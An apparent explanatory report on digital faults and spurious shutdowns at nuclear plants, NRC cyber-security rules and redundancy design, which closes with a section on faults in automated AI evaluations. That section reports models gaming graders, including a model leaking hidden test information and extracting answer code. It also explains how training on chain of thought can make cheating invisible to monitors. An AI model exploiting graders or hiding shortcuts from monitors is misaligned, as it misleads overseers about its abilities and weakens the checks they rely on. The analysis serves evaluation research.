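The representatives had a stronger case about the rest of the industry. They asked whether the NRC had reviewed which plants used remotely accessible controllers. Klein answered yes, but much of the work was still to come. The NRC had assessed four plants in 2004, and its staff had yet to review the self-assessments that all plants had completed in May 2007.

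### Does an accident count as a cyber incident?

Weiss thinks an unintentional fault can be a cyber incident. He told Krebs that people in information technology take "cyber" to mean attacks, whereas most cyber events in industrial control systems are unintentional. He also argued that if something can happen by accident, somebody can probably cause it on purpose and make it much worse.

An accident can reveal a weakness before an attacker uses it. The pump drives at Browns Ferry would have failed in the same way whether the network traffic came from a broken device or an attacker. At Hatch, restarting one office computer disturbed the feedwater supply, and an intruder who controlled that computer might have been able to do the same. If a plant files such an accident under equipment failure, its security staff may never see it.

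Accidents can be as harmful as attacks. Krebs cites a pipeline that ruptured near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, killing three young people and injuring eight others. Investigators found that a computer failure had kept the control room from relieving the pressure.

There are also good reasons to treat accidents and attacks separately. The risk calculation above assumes that faults happen at random, but an attacker can wait until a backup system is out for repair or disable several systems at once. Past accidents therefore provide a poor estimate of the risk from attacks. Engineers can repair an accidental fault and restart, but after an attack they also have to preserve evidence, warn other plants and consider whether the intruder has altered equipment that still seems to work.

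An accidental failure doesn't show that an outsider could cause the same failure. If the NRC was right about the Browns Ferry network, an attacker would first have needed to get into the plant. Counting every digital fault as a cyber incident would give US reactors 19 shutdowns from cyber incidents in eight years, which many readers would take to mean 19 attacks.

Weiss is most convincing about prevention, because many of the same measures stop both accidents and attacks. The distinction between accidents and attacks matters more for estimating risk and informing the public. The term "unintentional cyber incident" is accurate for Hatch and very probably for Browns Ferry, and it avoids suggesting an attack.

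Another complaint was that the nuclear industry learned too little from other users of the same equipment. Control Global's *So where in cyberspace is the nuclear power community?*, a blog post from a year after the letter to Klein, lists four control-system security events that the industry had largely ignored. Weiss's own company ran one of them, a conference, so the complaint was partly self-interested. Klein had pointed to the NRC's public meetings, which designers and users of commercial control systems could attend.

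### The 2009 cyber-security rule

The NRC issued the main US rule on cyber security at reactors, section 73.54 of its regulations, in March 2009. The rule did not originate with Browns Ferry or Hatch. The NRC had ordered plants to take some cyber-security measures in February 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It proposed the broader rule in October 2006, six months before its notice on Browns Ferry and well over a year before the Hatch shutdown.

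The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) mentions neither shutdown when explaining the rule's origins. It attributes the rule to the orders that followed the 2001 attacks and to inspections, mock assaults and reviews of plants' security plans. The two shutdowns may still have strengthened support for the rule while the NRC was completing it. In his letter, Klein answered questions about Browns Ferry partly by describing the new requirements, and an NRC official discussed them with Krebs in connection with Hatch.

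The eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires plants to provide "high assurance" that digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness are protected against cyber attacks. It also covers supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Each plant must identify the systems that need protection, defend them in several layers, and evaluate changes to them in advance.

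The rule covers only attacks, so an accidental flood of network traffic like the one at Browns Ferry would not in itself violate it. But some of the precautions it requires could also prevent accidents. Pump drives whose failure forces a scram could reasonably qualify for protection, and defending them against deliberate floods of traffic would also protect them from a faulty device. At Hatch, an inventory of connections might have led the company to separate the two computers sooner. The company already knew they could communicate, though, so it also needed to act on that information.

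The NRC published detailed guidance in January 2010, according to its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that 54 of the 55 operating plants had instead used an industry template, which the agency had accepted. The guidance and the template each list 147 security controls.

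Another NRC rule (2015) requires plants to notify the agency of certain cyber-security events. By June 2026 no plant had ever made a notification under it, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Plants had used the ordinary channels for safety and security events instead, so the number of cyber notifications doesn't show how many such events occurred.

### Where the rule stands in 2026

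Section 73.54 remains in force, but the NRC is inspecting for compliance less often and proposes to simplify some related requirements. It inspected each plant's cyber security every two years from 2022 to 2025, then moved to every three years in 2026. This cuts the number of inspections from 27 a year to 19, and each team now has one contractor instead of two. The Inspector General judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust but its guidance unclear. Inspectors had found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, though the count doesn't show how serious they were.

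The June 2026 proposal would keep the main cyber-security duties for existing plants. It would end the separate cyber notifications and direct plants to the channels they already use. Applicants for new reactors could choose between section 73.54 and a newer rule that scales protection to the possible consequences of an attack. The NRC would also cut about 19 per cent of the controls in its guidance to focus on safety and security rather than "general cybersecurity hygiene".

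That last change could matter for accidental faults, since keeping networks orderly and making changes carefully are largely matters of hygiene. Its immediate effect would be small because only one operating plant based its programme on the NRC's guidance.

The cyber provisions are a small part of a package that also covers guards, drug testing and background checks. In a press release, the NRC (2026) said the package would focus on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argued that the package would let owners dramatically weaken their defences against terrorists, mainly to save money. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry.

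Public comment closed on 27 July 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance timetable lists 11 January 2027 for the final rule. The security changes were evidently not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) called a different measure the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

Future reactors may be less isolated than Browns Ferry was in 2006. NRC staff warn in the slides *Cybersecurity Enhancements* that remote access and autonomous operation could undermine the current practice of defending a plant's network at its perimeter. Klein ruled out an outside attack largely because the pump drives had no remote access. After a similar data storm at a remotely operated reactor, investigators would need good records of network traffic to rule out an attack.

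## Why does redundancy not prevent these shutdowns, and what does?

Redundancy prevents a single broken part from causing a shutdown. It doesn't help when one fault disables all the redundant parts together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. At Browns Ferry, for example, the two recirculation pumps had separate drives, but the drives' controllers shared a network and locked up at the same time.

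### What voting removes

Protection systems use voting to reduce trips caused by false signals. Suppose three channels measure the water level, and the reactor scrams only if two of them read low. If one channel fails and reads low, the reactor keeps running while staff repair the channel. A false trip occurs only if a second channel also fails and reads low before they finish.

Let λ be the number of false signals each channel produces per year, and τ the repair time in years. With three channels, a first false signal appears 3λ times a year. The chance that either of the other two channels fails during the repair is about 2λτ, so independent faults cause spurious trips at a yearly rate of

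3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ

If each channel produces 0.1 false signals a year and a repair takes 8 of the year's 8,760 hours, the rate is

6 × 0.1² × 8/8,760 ≈ 0.000055

or one spurious trip in about 18,000 years. A single channel without voting would cause one every ten years.

Real channels don't fail entirely independently. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects every channel at once. Voting can't remove these failures, so the total becomes

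spurious trips per year ≈ 6λ²τ + βλ

With β at 5 per cent, the second term is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year, or one trip every 200 years, roughly 90 times the rate from independent faults. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, also multiplies the first term by (1−β)² to avoid counting shared failures twice, but this lowers the term only slightly. Ye notes that the first term is usually small enough to ignore.

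The table applies Ye's formulas, without that correction, to other voting arrangements. A dead channel is one that can't register a real low level.

| Channels needed for a trip | Spurious trips a year from independent faults | Spurious trips a year from shared faults | Average interval | Dead channels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.1 | Not separate | 10 years | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.2 | Not separate | 5 years | 1 |
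| 2 of 2 | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 200 years | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 200 years | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 200 years | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.005 | 200 years | 1 |

Requiring two channels to vote for a trip makes spurious trips 20 times rarer than with one channel. Requiring a third vote makes almost no further difference, because nearly all the remaining spurious trips come from shared faults. The fourth channel in a two-of-four vote mainly helps prevent missed trips.

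### How large is the shared fraction?

The 5 per cent is an assumption, but shared faults would matter more than independent ones for any β above 6λτ, which here is about 0.05 per cent.

Estimates of β come from maintenance records, checklists and expert judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values between 11 and 20 per cent, depending on the type of equipment. For transmitters that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, it suggested 15 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in an industry handbook. A β of 15 per cent would raise the rate in the example to one spurious trip every 67 years.

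Those figures are only a rough guide to spurious trips, because Hauge and colleagues counted hidden failures that would have stopped equipment from working when needed. Ye points out that β may be different for false signals. The figures also varied widely between installations, with some having no common-cause failures in a given type of equipment and others having an excessive share.

β can be close to 100 per cent when channels run identical software. A combination of readings that crashes a program will crash every channel that runs the program and receives those readings. Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, in *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, therefore treat redundant channels with the same software as completely dependent. They recommend a β between 0.1 and 10 per cent for functions that use different measurements and calculations. They chose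 this range by judgement because hard data are scarce.

Enzinna and colleagues worked for AREVA, which supplied the protection system they were modelling. They report that its processors had run for 250 million hours without a software common-cause failure. This is good evidence, but weaker than 250 million hours of independent testing would be, because four processors running the same program in one plant face nearly the same conditions. An hour of operation by all four is closer to one hour of testing than to four.

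The model also has a weakness when the shared part is a network. It makes shared faults proportional to λ, so using transmitters that fail half as often would appear to halve the shared faults too. But better transmitters wouldn't make broadcast storms any rarer, so the network needs a separate failure rate in the model.

### Shared causes in the plant's controls

Control systems often rely on separate pumps or backup controllers instead of voting. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each pump's controller fails once in ten years and takes 8 hours to repair. Independent failures would stop both pumps about once in 55,000 years. If the controllers share a network and a traffic storm disables them both once in 50 years, the plant will lose both pumps about 1,100 times as often.

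The NRC's 2016 plan for reviewing data communication systems warns that a path shared by many signals can become a single point of failure, and that its failure can have a larger effect than a comparable failure in an analogue system.

A backup network switch may not prevent a shutdown. Susquehanna Unit 2 had two switches in 2012, yet it lost control of its water level when a data storm locked up one of them. Redundant switches are usually connected to each other, so the storm may have spread from one to the other.

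A software fault can disable a main controller and its backup together. When a chip in the main controller burns out, the backup takes over and the pump keeps running. But if the main controller crashes because its program divided by zero, a backup running the same program on the same readings will probably crash too. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) notes that most redundant designs use similar platforms or software. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (2016) warns that digital technology may increase the potential for common-cause failures because it can introduce undetected design faults.

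The shared cause can also be a data source or a person. Two controllers that read level from the same transmitter will both respond to its errors. Bickel's records of digital protection systems include cases in which staff loaded the wrong constants into every channel. Because every channel had the same error, comparing them would not have revealed it.

### Dividing networks

A plant can put its two pump controllers on separate networks, so that a storm on one doesn't reach the other. If each network has a storm once in 50 years, the plant will lose one pump or the other about every 25 years. It will lose both by coincidence less than once in a million years, assuming again that each repair takes 8 hours. However, single-pump failures become more common, and even these may force the plant to reduce power.

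Separate networks also need more switches and cables, and operators' screens have to collect data from each network. A computer connected to two networks can carry a fault from one to the other. Software settings can divide a single switch into two virtual networks, but both stop if the switch fails.

The 2026 scram at Hatch Unit 1 shows both the benefit and the limit of dividing a plant network. Weiss and Iadonisi say the faulty switch was in the turbine control network. According to the NRC notification, the feedwater system maintained the water level after the scram, so the storm evidently didn't disable that system. But losing the turbine controls was enough to shut down the reactor.

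### Limiting traffic

A firewall or switch can cap the traffic that reaches a controller, as TVA's firewalls did after the Browns Ferry shutdown. According to the NRC notice on that event, firewalls can also report unusual traffic patterns, which might warn staff before a controller locks up. But a cap may discard genuine messages. If engineers base the cap on a quiet day's traffic, it may block data during a plant disturbance, when many readings change at once.

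Another approach is to keep the traffic constant. On many networks, devices transmit only when a reading changes, so traffic surges during a disturbance. Suppose 200 devices each broadcast 50 messages a second during such a surge, or 10,000 in total. The imaginary pump controller from the Browns Ferry example could handle only 7,000 a second while running its pump. If each device instead sends 10 messages a second at all times, the total stays at 2,000.

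Enzinna and colleagues describe AREVA's protection system as working this way, and argue that the constant load prevents data storms. It does prevent storms that the system's own devices might cause by responding to a disturbance, but a faulty device or a cabling loop could still add unscheduled traffic. Constant traffic also uses network capacity to resend unchanged readings, and engineers have to rework the schedule when they add a device.

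A controller can also have a separate processor for communication. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), guidance for reviewing digital safety equipment, recommends this for safety channels. The communications processor puts incoming data in a shared memory, and the processor that carries out the safety function reads it from there. The safety processor accepts no interruptions from outside its own division (one of the redundant, separated sets of safety equipment). It must also be able to finish its task on time without new data. The guidance lists broadcast storms among the credible communication faults.

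With this design, a storm could overwhelm the imaginary controller's communications processor without stopping the pump. The pump would keep running at its last commanded speed but would not respond to operators' commands over the network until the storm ended. The design also adds a processor and memory that can fail, and in a safety channel both must meet the full requirements for safety equipment.

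### One-way links

A one-way link lets monitoring data leave the control system but nothing return. One common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the control end and only a receiver at the other, so no software setting can reverse it. A link like this would have prevented the 2008 shutdown at Hatch, because the business computer could not have sent a reset to the control system. It would not have helped at Browns Ferry if, as the NRC believed, the storm started on the plant network.

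The sender gets no acknowledgement that a message arrived, so it has to repeat important data. Engineers also can't use the link to adjust or update the control system. They may instead bring updates in on a laptop or memory stick, which creates another way for faults to enter.

The NRC's draft guidance, *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), would have exempted a design with only a simple one-way link from the remaining criteria for communication between divisions. The 2009 version accepts two-way communication between safety equipment and other equipment, provided the design meets a list of restrictions.

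### Separating safety equipment from other systems

NRC regulations require plants to limit connections between protection and control systems "so as to assure that safety is not significantly impaired". Under the 2009 NRC guidance, a safety channel should not need information from outside its own division to perform its safety function, except when the divisions vote. Each division has to protect itself against bad messages rather than rely on the sender to work correctly. Votes and other vital messages should travel directly from sender to receiver over a dedicated cable.

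This separation prevents a fault in the control system from causing a false-signal trip or a missed trip. It can't prevent a shutdown when the fault causes a real disturbance in the plant. It requires separate transmitters, cables and processors, all of which need maintenance.

The guidance didn't apply to links between two pieces of non-safety equipment, so it would not have covered most of the connections involved at Browns Ferry and Hatch. It did address control faults that could contradict a plant's safety analysis. For example, if the analysis assumes that two control functions fail independently, one processor should not be able to disable both.

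The NRC closed this guidance in July 2023 after incorporating it into its broader guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023). The new guide endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard from the engineering association IEEE. Regulators also have an international position, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consensus Position on Data Communication Independence for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

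The 2023 guide covers safety systems, but most of the shutdowns began in ordinary controls. Weiss and Iadonisi argue that the main industrial cyber-security standards don't fill this gap. They found no broadly adopted guidance that recommends redundant switches in case one fails. They recommend measuring important quantities through a separate path, so operators can still see them if the main network fails.

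### Checking data quality

A controller with three transmitters can use the middle reading. If they read 26, 89 and 91 centimetres, it uses 89, and the false reading of 26 has no effect. This protects against one reading that is too high or too low, but not against two transmitters that share a blocked pipe or a wrong calibration.

A 2009 study for the NRC distinguishes communication failures, in which messages get lost, from information failures, in which a message appears valid but is wrong. Sequence numbers and time limits help mainly with lost messages, so detecting wrong information usually requires comparing it with other measurements.

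Some systems also change their voting rules when they detect a bad signal. *Relko Experience with Reliability Analyses of Safety Digital I&C* (Macsadiova, Sopira and Hlavac, 2014) describes protection computers that do this automatically. Such a system can respond to a fault without waiting for staff, but only if it has correctly identified the bad signal.

Each check adds software that may contain errors. The 2009 NRC guidance acknowledges that comparing sensors in different divisions can be useful, but recommends doing so outside the safety system. Otherwise, a fault in one division could affect another, and the extra code would make the safety software more complex.

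### Testing under heavy traffic

TVA found the weakness in its pump drives by testing them with heavy network traffic after the shutdown. The same test before installation would probably have revealed it. Engineers can connect a controller to a simulated pump, send frames at increasing rates and record when the controller's commands begin to arrive late. They also need to check whether the controller recovers when the traffic stops.

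The 2009 NRC guidance calls for this kind of testing in safety systems. Applicants should work out the true data rate, including the addresses and checks that accompany each reading, and confirm by testing how much traffic the system can tolerate. For ordinary controls, Weiss and Iadonisi found no recommendation from the US cyber-security agency CISA to test switches under operating conditions. They would check whether a switch handles loops correctly and whether its failure could freeze displays or block automatic protective actions.

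Testing on a running plant could cause the shutdown it is meant to prevent, so staff need to test on a replica or while the reactor is already shut down. A replica gives reliable results only if its software and settings match the plant's. Even then, testers will find only the problems triggered by the network traffic they choose to send.

### Controlling updates

According to Enzinna and colleagues, maintenance and updates after installation introduced about 36 per cent of the failures in general experience with digital control equipment. A plant can reduce these failures by recording the approved software version and settings of every device and checking each replacement against that record. If Weiss and Iadonisi are right about the replacement switch at Hatch Unit 1, such a check could have caught the disabled loop protection.

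Staff can also update redundant equipment one piece at a time. If they update the second pump controller a month after the first, a fault in the update that appears within that month stops only one pump. But a fault may stay dormant for longer than that and end up in both controllers.

The 2009 NRC guidance recommends physically blocking changes to safety software during operation, for example by unplugging a cable or using a key switch that breaks the circuit. A lock that relies on software isn't acceptable, and a workstation should be able to change only one division at a time.

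The main drawback of these controls is delay, which leaves known faults, including security weaknesses, in equipment for longer. During a staged update, the old and new versions also have to work together, and a mismatch between them can cause a new fault.

### When preventing one error causes the other

Some defences reduce spurious shutdowns by slowing the protection system. Suppose engineers require the imaginary reactor's water level to stay below the 30-centimetre setpoint for two seconds before a scram. Brief interference then no longer trips the reactor. If the level is falling by 2 centimetres a second, the scram comes at 26 centimetres instead of 30, which hardly matters. After a large pipe break, the level might fall by 20 centimetres a second, and the scram would come with the water 10 centimetres below the reference mark.

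Holding the last good value when a signal drops out can also delay a scram. In the same pipe break, each second of holding would let the water level fall another 20 centimetres before the scram. Raising the setpoint to compensate would bring back some of the spurious trips.

Diverse equipment involves a different trade-off, because it can make missed trips much rarer while increasing spurious ones. Suppose a plant has two protection systems from different manufacturers, and each causes 0.005 spurious trips a year and misses one in 10,000 genuine demands. If either system can scram the reactor, spurious trips double to 0.01 a year. With the range of β that Enzinna and colleagues recommend for differing functions, both systems would miss the same demand only once in every 100,000 to 10 million demands.

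If a shutdown required a trip signal from both systems, spurious trips would almost disappear, but missed trips would double to about one in 5,000 demands. Designers usually let either system trip the reactor on its own, so diversity in a protection system tends to add spurious shutdowns.

In a control system, a diverse backup can prevent a shutdown by keeping a pump running when the main controller's software crashes. But the device that switches between the controllers can fail or switch unnecessarily, and staff have to learn and maintain two products.

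Fewer spurious trips can also make a plant safer. Ye notes that frequent trips undermine operators' trust in a safety function, which may lead them to bypass it, and that each restart creates opportunities for human error. IEC 61511, an international standard for process industries, requires designers to specify the maximum acceptable spurious trip rate for each safety function. The best measures remove false signals at their source. For example, a controller that can withstand a storm of network traffic reduces spurious shutdowns without slowing the protection system's response.

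The NRC's policy on digital common-cause failure dates from 1993. Its guidance recognises that such a failure can either disable a safety function or operate equipment when nothing requires it. The NRC treats the second kind as an initiating event, so a plant's analysis has to consider its possible consequences. A commenter on an earlier draft objected that the guidance listed failures to address without giving methods or acceptance criteria.

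The policy has since become more flexible. According to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*, the commission agreed in May 2023 that applicants could use risk estimates to justify how much diversity their most important systems need. The staff then updated the guidance, as the NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* records. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, last updated in May 2026, lists common-cause failure as a current research topic. One project is examining whether a systematic hazard analysis could replace some diversity.

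### Have these defences reduced shutdowns?

There is some evidence that redundancy and data checks reduce shutdowns, but almost none that defences against shared faults do. The best evidence comes from Oconee, but the trips its new controls prevented involved single faults. NEI reports that the upgraded controls at McGuire and Catawba can also detect bad data automatically, but again gives no trip counts.

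Macsadiova and colleagues report a very low frequency of spurious actuations in the digital protection systems they analysed, based on reliability models rather than counts of shutdowns. The models use an assumed probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand for common-cause failures.

No study cited here compares shutdowns before and after a plant divided its networks, limited traffic or installed one-way links. Such a study would need a lot of data. If every US plant adopted a defence that halved the recent national rate of about 2.4 digital trips a year, there would be about 24 trips in the ten years before the change and about 12 in the ten years after. That difference is only about twice the variation expected from chance. Trips caused by network faults alone are rarer, and a single plant would have too few trips for a useful comparison.

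Equipment tests can provide evidence much sooner. Engineers could flood a pump drive with network traffic, repeat the test with a firewall in place, and see whether the drive keeps running. This would show whether the firewall works against that kind of traffic, but not how many shutdowns it will prevent. The NRC notice describes TVA's firewalls but doesn't report a test of the drives behind them.

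## What faults have automated AI evaluations shown?

An automated AI evaluation turns measurements into a number that people can compare with a limit, much as a reactor's protection system does. AI companies and outside testers use these evaluations to judge what new models can do. If a score also served as a pause trigger (a condition, agreed in advance, for slowing or stopping AI development), the trigger would depend on the software that produces the score. Faults reported in 2025 and 2026 raised some scores and lowered others, sometimes by a large amount.

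### From task to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. Each comes from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects that a programmer later fixed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs its own evaluations, describes how a model's attempt is scored.

The model receives a description of the problem and a copy of the project's code inside a container, an isolated software environment. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the container and returns the results. This continues until the model submits its changes or exceeds a limit on how much text it may process. A grader then runs the project's tests on the changed code, and the model solves the task only if every test passes. Another program collects the results and calculates the percentage of tasks solved.

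Faults can occur at any step of an automated evaluation. The task description may leave out a requirement, or the container may lack software that the tests need. The grader may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Data may get lost between programs or go to the wrong one, and the final calculation may contain a mistake.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because defects in the original SWE-bench could make models look worse than they were. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 original problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Many defects remained after the review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious defects in the tests or descriptions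 of 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks.

The most common defect, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

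The 82 defective tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. A model that fixed every problem as described but couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score about 84 per cent.

The same tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks, to review code the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would have refused to merge many of the changes. Some of these rejections may reflect a higher standard rather than a grading error, since maintainers can turn down working code because it is hard to read. Either way, the pass rate overstates how often a model's work is ready to use.

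### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI also found a fault that raised scores. The tasks come from public code, which developers use to train models, so a model's training data may include the solution. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

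This exposure can let a model pass a defective test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name from a later version of the software.

The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit, close to the 84 per cent ceiling. But by 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests models, listed a top score of 97 per cent, for Claude Opus 5. If the tests were the same, that model passed about 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82 defective ones. Exposure to the solutions probably explains much of this, though newer models may also be better at guessing what a test requires.

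### Broken environments and tight limits

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some of their tests need internet access, for example, and some projects need conflicting software versions. If a model failed all 16 for such reasons, its score would drop by 3.2 percentage points. The real effect seems much smaller. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9 per cent on another group's run of the full set and would have scored 59.8 per cent without the 16. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so the two models' scores weren't strictly comparable.

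Changing the set-up around the model had a larger effect. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and text limits, then retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher, so the old set-up had understated what they could do. Epoch AI's main graph now shows only results from the new version.

An environment can also make a task too easy. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that follows the reported problem, because that history includes the human solution.

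Epoch AI also corrected an error in its recorded data. Its programs had been miscounting the text that Google's models produced while reasoning. That count helps determine when a model must stop and submit its work, so an undercount would let a model produce more text than its competitors before stopping. Epoch AI didn't expect the correction to change any existing score.

### Models that exploit the grader

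METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not get a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In some tasks, the model's early submission contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

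The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other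 benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR's usual rule works only for cheating that testers detect, since the grader counts undetected cheating as success. In its earlier evaluations, METR (2025) found cheating by monitoring the reasoning that models wrote as they worked. This method misses exploits if a model stops mentioning them in its reasoning.

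### Training faults that made reasoning less informative

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Several developers try to keep the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, away from that program. If the program penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down.

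*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. The fault was in training rather than in an evaluation, and it didn't directly change a capability score. But it made monitoring less informative, because testers who relied on the written reasoning could miss shortcuts that the model no longer mentioned.

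OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar faults. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are more difficult to measure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to grading in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. These faults resemble the misaddressed message in a plant network, because in both cases genuine data reached a program that should not have used it.

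Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed Anthropic's error. If 8 per cent of samples show a fault, the chance that 100 of them all look normal is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,000. But a separate error, in Claude Opus 4.6, affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Inspecting 100 samples would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding that one.

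### Errors in the final calculation

A calculation can distort the result even when every grade is correct. METR's software tests contain about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. To turn the passes and failures into a time horizon, METR fits a curve:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

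Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). If a model solves 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, its time horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. With β at 1, this is 8 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve to a β of 0.9, the time horizon rises to 9.3 hours, although the model has solved no more tasks. For a weak model that solves only 20 per cent of two-hour tasks, the same change lowers the time horizon from 30 minutes to about 26.

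When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A broken environment that caused a few failures on trivial tasks could therefore raise a strong model's time horizon.

A few tasks can also change a result substantially. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced the Opus 4.6 result from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the result fell mostly because it is sensitive to a few long tasks, on which this model did unusually well.

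The task lengths are uncertain too. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, and one rough correction would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30 per cent. But METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

Such uncertainties matter more as models approach the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would add data at the top of the curve, but their lengths are more expensive to measure because skilled people take longer to complete them.

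### How a grader can move a model across a limit

Suppose a trigger is set at 50 per cent of tasks solved. A model truly solves 40 per cent, but the grader wrongly passes one in six of its failures. The measured score is

40 + 60 × 1/6 = 50 per cent

so the model reaches the trigger although its real ability is 10 points below it. This is the counterpart of a false-signal trip. Now suppose another model truly solves 60 per cent, and the grader wrongly fails one in six of its successes:

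60 − 60 × 1/6 = 50 per cent

This model appears to be barely at the limit. A slightly stricter grader would put it below the limit, which would be the equivalent of a missed trip.

An error rate of one in six is realistic, at least for correct solutions marked as failures. In SWE-bench Verified, 82 of the 500 tasks are defective, which implies that a model that could fix every problem as described but had never seen the solutions would wrongly fail about 16% of them.

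Adding tasks reduces random error but leaves the grader's 10-point error unchanged. Chance alone typically moves a score near 50 per cent by about 5 points with 100 tasks and by about 2 points with 600. Repeating the evaluation with the same grader doesn't remove the grader's error either, for the same reason that voting between reactor channels can't remove a common-cause failure.

Testers can correct the score if they know how often the grader is wrong:

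true rate = (measured rate − wrong passes) ÷ (1 − wrong passes − wrong failures)

In the first example, the grader wrongly passes 1/6 of failures and never wrongly fails a success, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833, or 40 per cent. However, error rates may differ between models. If testers measure them on an honest model and then evaluate one that exploits the grader, they will correct for too few wrong passes.

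### Do faults more often raise or lower scores?

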